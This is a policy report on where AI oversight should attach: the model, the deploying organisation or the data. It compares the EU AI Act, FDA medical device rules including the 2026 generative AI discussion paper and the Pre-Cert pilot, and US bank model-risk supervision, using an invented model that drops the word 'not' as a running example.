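# Should AI oversight attach to the model, the deploying organisation or the data?

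## What oversight can attach to

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of public authorities that set rules for AI, check whether organisations follow them, and step in when something goes wrong. Lawmakers must first decide what the rules apply to, which is called the unit of regulation. This unit varies in other fields. Medicines regulators approve a product, banking supervisors license a company and keep monitoring it, and data protection authorities oversee personal information wherever it goes. For AI, the candidates include the model, the company that trained it, the organisation that uses it and the data behind it.

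The choice is hardest for AI that isn't built for a particular task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building AI. A company that makes a tenant-screening program starts with that task and trains the program on past examples of it, so both the company and the regulator know what to test. The makers of a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, don't choose a task and first train it to predict missing words in enormous quantities of writing. The finished model can draft a contract, write software or tell a child a story, and each use raises different concerns under a different body of law.

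### Models, systems and products

People use "model" and "system" loosely, which has legal consequences because the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024) places some duties on whoever supplies a model and others on whoever supplies a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed official documents and academic papers and counted 83 definitions of a system or something close to it, but only 43 of a model. They propose a distinction that an engineer can check. A model consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture, the plan of calculations that turns an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the settings and extra parts that connect them.

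On this definition, the standing instructions that a software company writes to steer a chatbot belong to the system, as does a database where the chatbot looks up facts. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters added to a finished model, belongs to the model. Filters that block bad requests or answers are hard to classify, since some of them contain trained parameters. Companies' labels are little help, because Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model to the public, also covers safety filters outside the model.

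A product is what a customer buys under a name. It may be just a system, like a chatbot subscription, or something larger that contains one, like a car. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, require such a model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however its maker sells it.

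### From developer to user

Several organisations may be involved between a model's training and its effects on people. The developer trains the original model, and a modifier retrains or adapts it. A software vendor builds the result into a system, decides what the system is for, and writes its instructions and safeguards. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the system in its own work, and the user is the person who operates it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain in much the same way and allocates duties partly by who controls what. A developer controls the training data and the built-in safety measures, but only a deployer can assign someone to oversee the system while it runs. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever puts a model or a system on the market under their own name. Developers, vendors and, in some circumstances, modifiers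 can all be providers.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, start the chain further back, with chip makers, cloud companies and suppliers of data. They warn that one company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, holds a vast stock of data through YouTube, trains models and runs the Gemini app.

An invented example, used throughout this report, illustrates these roles. A developer trains a single language model and licenses a copy to a modifier, which retrains it on doctors' notes. A vendor builds the retrained version into a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the record, and a hospital buys the tool. Another vendor connects the original model to a bank's lending rules and sells the bank an assistant that reads loan applications and suggests whether to approve them. A taxi fleet buys a dispatch assistant, also built on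 the original model, that takes bookings and sends instructions to drivers.

Suppose the model sometimes drops the word "not" in long passages. The hospital's record then lists a patient as tolerating penicillin when they do not, a loan applicant who has not missed a payment is recorded as having missed one, and a driver is told to use a bridge that the police have closed. The developer could retrain the model, each vendor could add a check, and the hospital could require a doctor to read every note before signing it. But the hospital sees only one odd note and the bank one odd refusal, so neither has reason to contact the other.

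Retraining also makes blame harder to assign. In American product liability law, a company that supplies a component is generally liable for an injury only if the component is defective, or becomes defective when someone fits it into the larger product, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it. Wang and colleagues argue that this rule works only while the component stays recognisable. Once the modifier has retrained the model on doctors' notes, a court would have to work out whether the error that dropped the "not" came with the original model or got worse during retraining, which makes litigation long and expensive.

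### Four questions in one

"What does oversight attach to?" sounds like a single question. Huq (2026), in *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, has already pulled the wider subject apart into what the law targets (computing power, data or models), who regulates, and what form the law takes. The "what" needs splitting again, into four:

- the trigger, which is the fact that brings a law into play, such as a medical claim or an amount of spending;
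- the duty-holder, the person or organisation that must then act;
- the thing that the regulator examines, which might be a device, a set of accounts or a company's procedures;
- the thing that the remedy acts on. A recall pulls products back from their buyers, a fine takes money from a company, the loss of a licence stops it trading, and a deletion order destroys data or a model.

For a drug, a bank and a car the answers run, in outline, as follows.

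| | Drug | Bank | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A claim to treat or prevent illness | Taking deposits from the public | A new type of vehicle going on sale; a person driving it on the road |
| Duty-holder | The company that seeks approval | The licensed company and, in some countries, its senior managers | The manufacturer for the design; the driver for the driving |
| What the regulator examines | Trial results, the label, the factory | Capital, lending and internal controls | The vehicle against safety standards; the driver's skill |
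| What the remedy acts on | The approval, and batches already in pharmacies | The licence, the managers, the company's money | Every affected car, whoever owns it now; the driver's licence |

Drug law applies to a substance because of what somebody claims about it. Banking law regulates loans only through the company that makes them, and a bank that sells its loans to an investor does not transfer its licence with them. A car recall still applies however many times the car is sold, while a driving licence stays with the driver. Anyone who proposes to regulate AI "like drugs" or "like banks" is therefore proposing four things at once, and may want only one or two of them.

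A regulator can object to how a model's training data was used but direct its order at the deployed system, as happened in Italy in 2023. The Italian data protection authority objected, among other things, to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT. Its order applied to the ChatGPT service in Italy, which stopped and then resumed after OpenAI added notices and new rights for users. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI did not make clear in public whether it had removed the personal data from earlier training.

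Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to limit who could use its database of faceprints, the numerical descriptions its software uses to recognise people. The settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which the company could still sell without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia held that the faceprints were themselves biometric data, and Clearview may not operate there. Sun and colleagues attribute most of this difference to each place's privacy laws rather than to how anyone defines a model, which suggests that definitions have a limited effect on oversight.

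A Shanghai court had to choose more directly between the model and the system built on it. The two makers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, argued that its sexual content came from that model. In September 2025 the court looked at the instructions they had written and the safeguards they had set, and convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. They have appealed. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has acted on the model instead. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, it has ordered companies to delete the models they had trained in response to egregious data misuse.

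### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose, and general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that a system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under existing EU safety law, which could include medical software. The provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and deployers must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, pass information to the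 companies that build on them, and respect copyright law. A model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it and reduce large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. In the invented example, the bank's loan assistant has a listed purpose. The status of the hospital's note-taker depends on whether it counts as medical software that needs an outside check, and that of the taxi dispatcher may depend on how it shares out jobs among drivers. The model beneath all three falls under the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into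 force today* (2026).

### Use and computing power

Wang and colleagues would rather attach most rules to the use, such as a hiring decision, a loan or a legal document, whatever tool produced it. They argue that the many uses of one model have no common purpose, so a rule about the model can only target what they do share, which tends to be size or training computation (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). Such rules are broad and shallow, and they encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random, to make altered crops that fell outside the law and may be no safer.

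Wang and colleagues concede that rules on use also have a weakness. If a regulator acts only after someone has engineered a pandemic, the harm cannot be undone. They accept rules on the technology itself when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Computing power can trigger duties on a developer, as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations does, though whether lawmakers should measure the model or the company is disputed. Authorities can also oversee the chips and data centres themselves, as when the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that computing power is attractive to regulate because officials can count chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the advanced chips. But medical researchers need the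 same chips as weapons designers, and a developer that learns to train a dangerous model with less computation escapes notice.

### Five tests

A unit of regulation that works well in its home sector may do badly with a general-purpose model. Five tests bring out the differences.

1. Does oversight start before harm? A fine after a patient's death does nothing for the patient. Checks before sale can help, though only with faults that somebody thought to look for. The missing "not" turns up in long passages, and a tester who used short ones would pass the model.

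2. Does it survive a change of owner? The developer might sell the model, or publish it with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. If every duty rests on the original company, the people who now hold the model may have none.

3. Does it survive a change of purpose? Suppose the hospital's doctors start asking the note-taker which drug to prescribe. The vendor's brochure still describes a clerical tool.

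4. Does it reach whoever can fix the fault? Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider", and Curl and Rozenshtein treat the search for that party as one of the main considerations in designing a rule. For the missing "not" it is probably the developer, because the bank can switch its assistant off but cannot retrain the model. For a loan officer who accepts every suggestion without reading it, it is the bank.

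5. Does it avoid repeated work? The hospital, the bank and the taxi fleet could each pay someone to test the same model for the same fault, and learn the same thing three times. Checks that look alike are not always repeats, however. Only a trial in the hospital will reveal whether the note-taker can follow a conversation on its noisiest ward.

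## Approving the product: medical devices

People who say that a regulator should test AI before the public gets it often have medical device law in mind. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices ranging from surgical gloves to pacemakers, and has authorised well over a thousand that contain AI. Most of these do one narrow job, such as marking a possible stroke on a brain scan. The FDA judges a named product for a stated purpose, on evidence about that product, rather than judging the underlying technology in general.

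### From a claim to a clearance

Approval starts with whether the product is a medical device, which depends on what its maker intends it to do. The statutory definition, which appears in FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for curing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA determines intent mainly from labels, advertisements and sales talk. A language model on general sale is therefore not a device, even if it has learned a lot of medicine, but a product that uses the same model and is marketed for diagnosing skin cancer is one.

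The FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington research group. The hypothetical hospital's note-taker probably falls into this category, because its vendor sells it as a clerical tool. If so, the FDA would not check whether it drops the word "not" from its notes.

Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines what evidence it needs. Congress created three classes in 1976. Class I products, such as bandages, need only general controls, which include registering with the FDA. Class II products must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III products, such as pacemakers, need full approval before sale.

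The usual route for class II devices is a filing called a 510(k), after a section of the Act. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often using laboratory tests or stored patient data without a clinical trial. If no comparable product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new type of device, writes special controls for it, and lets later products claim equivalence to it. The maker of a class III device must show that it is safe and effective with its own evidence, usually from trials. Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route.

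A clearance covers the product as its maker described it. The maker must file again for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company first decides for itself whether a change needs a new filing, and it keeps a record of the changes it considers too small to report. This process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker improves every month.

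The FDA allows for changes to a device after authorisation through the predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each might bring, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. A company could then retrain its stroke detector on images from a new scanner without filing again, as long as the detector still reached the agreed accuracy. The first such plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert. The plans work when the maker knows in advance what will change and controls those changes.

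### Advice that a doctor can check

In 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition of a device altogether. Clinical decision support software helps a health professional decide what to do about a patient, and it escapes FDA oversight if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from monitoring equipment.
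2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In guidance from 2022, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly. Software that gave one specific recommendation counted as a device, while software that offered a list of options might not, which gave vendors a reason to add unnecessary options. Under revised guidance from January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other criteria. Because this is an enforcement policy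 and the statute has not changed, the FDA could reverse it without going back to Congress.

Much now depends on the fourth criterion, which is hard to apply to a language model. A program that applies a published guideline can show the doctor the guideline and the blood result that triggered it. A language model can also generate reasons, but they may not describe how it reached its answer, and a busy doctor may not read them. When software qualifies for the exemption, its maker files nothing with the FDA, and the hospital becomes the first organisation with a reason to test it.

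European law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but it exempts less software. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to inspect the maker's quality system and technical documents. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Its Court of Justice held in 2017 that a program that used patients' data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though doctors made the final decision. Many of the same products will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules.

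### How cleared devices have fared

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's public list against the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. For most of the recalled devices, the maker had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices on the list but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

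Public information is limited even for devices that have not been recalled. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examines the FDA's summaries of 691 devices that it cleared between 1995 and 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not describe the study design, and about 95% gave no demographic details of the patients. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and makers had recalled 40.

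Neither study proves that missing validation caused the recalls. Large companies sell more units and employ more people to report faults, which may explain much of their share, and a software recall often means just an automatic update. The timing is stronger evidence of a link, because faults that surface within months of launch are the ones better testing beforehand was most likely to catch, and the 510(k) route often doesn't require that testing. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. If a radiologist accepts a wrong reading, no report reaches the maker or the FDA.

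These figures come almost entirely from narrow software, and sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device built on a language model. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, quoted a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, as saying that none of the more than 1,500 authorised AI devices was generative. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device filings, names a product called UpDoc and gives its file number, K253281, and its clearance date, 23 December 2025.

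The two accounts may be using "generative" differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, used under a clinician's supervision, so an official could say that the language model handles the conversation and the protocol determines the clinical decision. Some devices on the official list may also use newer technology than their descriptions suggest. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, makers describe new architectures with the established term "deep learning" because this makes it easier to show equivalence to an older product. A specific file number is better evidence than a general denial, so the FDA seems to have cleared at least one product that contains a language model, though neither source names a device in which the model itself makes the clinical decision.

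### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA set out its thinking about such products in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. According to the agency's web page, the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also left open whether the ideas would fit its existing legal powers. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance documents took years to follow.

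Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's paper, describes a risk grid with two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving general information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how badly a patient could be harmed if somebody relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, with no doctor involved, ranks below software that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke on its own.

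The FDA would consider more than the wording of an answer. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" might not make a direct instruction any less direct. The agency would also consider where a conversation is likely to go, since a chat that begins with general information can end up telling the patient what to do. Device law has traditionally relied on what the maker claims. Here the FDA is moving towards judging what the software does, which would help if the hospital's doctors began asking the note-taker which drug to prescribe. However, the grid would apply only to software that is already a device, and Covington notes that the FDA does not explain in the paper how to tell whether software is one. The FDA also does not explain how positions on the grid relate to classes I, II and III.

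Testing is also difficult, because nobody can try every question a patient might ask. When the FDA announced the paper, it called the paper's approach "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". An examiner cannot test a medical student with every possible patient either, so the examiner tests a sample of skills and then observes the student at work.

For a device, the equivalent of the written examination is benchmarking, a large set of tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA suggests, which fall into four groups:

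- Safety covers whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its scope when a user tries to push it out, and admits uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly.
- Generalisability covers whether answers hold up across repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations, and across groups of patients with different accents or levels of literacy.
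- Agentic competence, for software that carries out a series of steps by itself, covers planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before doing something irreversible.

The maker would set the pass marks in advance. The graders, including any that were language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the company that trained the model.

The FDA's equivalent of the supervised placement is what it calls clinical confirmation. The maker might run the device on old cases, or run it alongside real care without showing doctors its answers. Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge how the device handled real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device. For questions with no single right answer, the comparison might be with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in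 practice.

A tester who worked through the long conversations in the generalisability group would have a fair chance of catching the missing "not". In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) finds the methods reasonable but less new than they look, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz argues that pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device must do, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose answers vary.

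### The model underneath

The FDA would test the finished device as its users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted by Innolitics. It would do so because a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that others build on, can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, depending on what the vendor builds around it. The FDA's authority also fits a finished device better. The statutory definition of a device includes components, but the agency's rules put the main duties on whoever makes the finished product and exempt most suppliers of parts from registering.

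The vendor is therefore responsible for a part that it didn't make, may not be able to inspect, and cannot stop from changing. If a developer replaced the model behind its online service, the vendor would be selling a device that the FDA has never reviewed. A change plan doesn't easily solve this, because the vendor would have to describe in advance a change that another company will design. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help a vendor detect and respond to such updates. A contract could require notice of changes or a fixed version of the model, and the vendor could rerun the original benchmarks after each change and compare the scores. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a change could require anything from a note in the vendor's own files to a new FDA authorisation.

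The FDA suggests a voluntary master file to give it more information about the model. Existing device master files let a supplier give the agency confidential information that its customers can refer to but not read. Hall Render lists what a developer might include: the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures, health-related test results, safety filters, and commitments about updates. A vendor would cite the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the vendor would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

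This would save ten vendors that build on one model from each having to get the same facts from its developer, and an FDA reviewer who read about a tendency to drop negations could look for it in all ten products. But no developer has to take part. Innolitics quotes the FDA's reference to a "limited incentive to disclose", and for a company whose model serves millions of customers, the medical market may be too small to justify disclosing the information. The bank with the loan assistant would also learn nothing from the file, though its product has the same fault.

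### Where the comments disagree

*GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that more than 500 comments arrived and that their advice varied widely. A central dispute is who should be responsible for the device. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because they say a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

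That argument is strong for a fault in the model but weaker for a fault in how a hospital uses it. "Makers" could mean the vendor or the developer, and under the FDA's approach the vendor would be responsible.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) sets out the position of a business group whose members include device makers, model developers and healthcare systems. The Chamber supports using the two-axis grid to decide how much evidence a maker should produce, but objects to using it to decide a device's class or route to market, which the statute already governs. It warns that sharp lines between the grid's boxes would tempt companies to design around them instead of reducing the risk, and that the FDA has not given its reviewers a consistent way to place a device on it. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" in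 testing because it implies a general ability, and would rather test the specific tasks that a device performs.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews an output before it affects a patient, and not to treat software for patients as riskier by default. The FDA worries that patients cannot judge whether such software's answers are right. Taking account of human review works against what the hospital and doctors' groups want. If a device gets a lower risk rating because a doctor checks its answers, the doctor has to check them and is likely to take on some of the responsibility.

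The FDA has also raised the contentious possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might rerun benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, or watch for a gradual decline in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with these filings, favours this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, but its point about versions holds regardless.

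Lenz doubts that the bargain will happen. The FDA has said before that data gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. The FDA may also need new legal powers to put the monitoring ideas into practice. Without the power to require monitoring, it would be giving up evidence it can demand in exchange for evidence it can only request. An earlier consultation on monitoring drew more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reported a similar split, with patients calling for stronger reporting and device companies asking the FDA to use its existing rules.

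After an FDA advisory committee met on generative AI in November 2024, industry and medical groups disagreed about whether the law itself needed to change. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology, whose members use more AI devices than most doctors, wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

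### Pre-Cert: appraising the company instead

The FDA has tried judging the maker instead of the product. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, on the theory that software changes too quickly for a review of every version. If a company could show that it built software well and monitored its products after sale, the agency might give each product a lighter review. Nine companies joined, including Apple, Samsung and Roche.

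FDA staff carried out "excellence appraisals", looking at each company's culture of quality and at measurable indicators of its performance. They then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of the usual paperwork. For products the agency had already reviewed, they reviewed the filings again with a summary of the appraisal in place of some software documents. For new products, they assembled a mock file from the appraisal and a shortened review, and compared the result with an ordinary De Novo review, which still decided whether the product could go on sale.

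Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company had passed, which they would accept, or a detailed report that they could examine themselves. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen the appraisals first-hand. A regulator that only partly trusts a company therefore saves little work in reviewing its products.

Several of the problems that ended the pilot in September 2022 were legal. Under American law on government paperwork, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, and the FDA had kept the pilot to nine companies. It had also limited formal use of the new approach to De Novo products, so very few devices were available to test. The FDA could not require the companies to provide more than the law already demanded, and what they volunteered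 varied too much between companies to produce a repeatable method. With so little evidence, the FDA could not determine whether companies that scored well also made safer devices.

The De Novo route caused a further problem because it creates rules for a type of product. If the FDA had cleared a participant's device on special terms, it could not have limited those terms to the company that had earned them. Any other company could have claimed equivalence to the device and come under the same terms without being appraised. The agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new one would require Congress to change the law.

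## Supervising the organisation: banks and their suppliers

Banking supervisors can judge the company itself, a power the FDA lacked in its Pre-Cert pilot. A bank needs a licence to take deposits from the public, and the licence brings continuing supervision of the whole business, whatever tools it uses. Supervisors examine how the bank chooses, tests and controls its software, and can require it to change those practices, but no authority approves its lending software before the bank starts using it.

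### What the licence allows

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national licence. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks with state licences alongside the states' own agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI.

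Examiners work inside the largest banks all year and examine the others every 12 to 18 months. They can read internal files, question staff and review randomly chosen loans without first suspecting a problem. Routine examinations now include questions about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches (ways to shut a system down), according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). In June, regulators were still asking questions rather than telling banks what to do, according to sources quoted in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

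An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that the bank's board must see. The bank's managers must fix the weakness. If they don't, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its executives or, in the end, terminate its deposit insurance. The bank cannot excuse a mistake by blaming a supplier's software, because the licence and the duties belong to the bank.

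American examiners recently lost some of this power. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that limits when examiners can issue a matter requiring attention. The bank must have broken a banking-related law, or departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or cost the deposit insurance fund money. For anything less, the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*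 (2026).

The agencies want examiners to put financial risks ahead of "policies, process, documentation", which make up most of a bank's controls on a model. Suppose the invented bank's loan assistant refuses 200 good applicants. The applicants lose a house or a business because of an error that costs the bank only a little interest. An examiner could no longer demand better testing just because the bank had tested the assistant carelessly, unless the bank had also broken the law. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the agencies to scrap the higher bar, warning that it could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

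### Checking a model inside a bank

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and supervisors have a method for checking how they use them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. It covered any method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong, or because somebody uses a sound model for the wrong job.

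1. Inventory. The bank lists every model that it uses or is building, with each one's purpose, owner and known limits. Without the list, nobody could say which decisions a faulty model had affected.
2. Independent validation. People who did not build the scorecard examine its design and data and compare its predictions with what happened. If it gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 should have defaulted. If 500 did, the scorecard is too generous to borrowers of that kind.
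3. Effective challenge. At every stage, experts question the builders' assumptions. They need enough knowledge to find the flaws, enough independence to report them and enough standing to force a change. An analyst whose bonus depends on the launch fails the second condition.
4. Monitoring. The bank repeats the comparisons after launch, because borrowers and the economy change. It can then recalibrate the scorecard, add a safety margin to its results or replace it.

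Steps two and four have a gap when applied to lending. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan, so when the scorecard wrongly refuses someone, the mistake does not appear in the default figures.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a looser version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps all four steps, but the agencies now describe an inventory as common industry practice, and they care more about how rigorous a validation is than about where the validators sit in the organisation. For a low-stakes model, a bank may do no more than identify and monitor it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell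 points out. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can criticise it if poor control of a model leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. According to an opinion column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the old guidance was in effect a rule.

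Generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, fall outside the new guidance. In a footnote the agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. The column criticises the agencies for removing the old framework and offering nothing for these tools. Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance as still requiring banks to manage them under the expectations that apply to everything they do. Both are right, but an examiner who has only general expectations to rely on has much less to cite. The exclusion is also inconsistent with supervising the organisation, because a bank can make the same lending decision with a scorecard or a language model, yet detailed guidance covers only the scorecard.

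The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which applies mostly to generative and agentic tools. Following an executive order, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" for what American law used to call artificial intelligence. Examiners start from what could go wrong. For example, a simple program that is allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

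Several of the suggestions are useful for the loan assistant. The bank could write down what the assistant should and should not be used for, which data it may read and when a person must step in. It could also monitor average performance and rare events that would do serious harm, such as the dropped "not". But the framework lists these only as things a bank "may" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations of banks, though it shows them what examiners are likely to ask.

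In April the agencies also promised, in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a formal request for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. OCC's running list, *2026 Bulletins* (2026), includes no such request up to 2 December. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

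### Telling an applicant why

In the United States, every lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them, normally within 30 days. This rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, and it applies however the lender reaches its decisions. Reasons such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are not enough, and the reasons given must be the ones that actually drove the decision.

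The duty rests on the lender, even if it bought its model from another company. If the supplier cannot explain a refusal, the lender cannot write an honest letter giving the reasons. The lender has to get those reasons from the supplier or stop using the model to make decisions.

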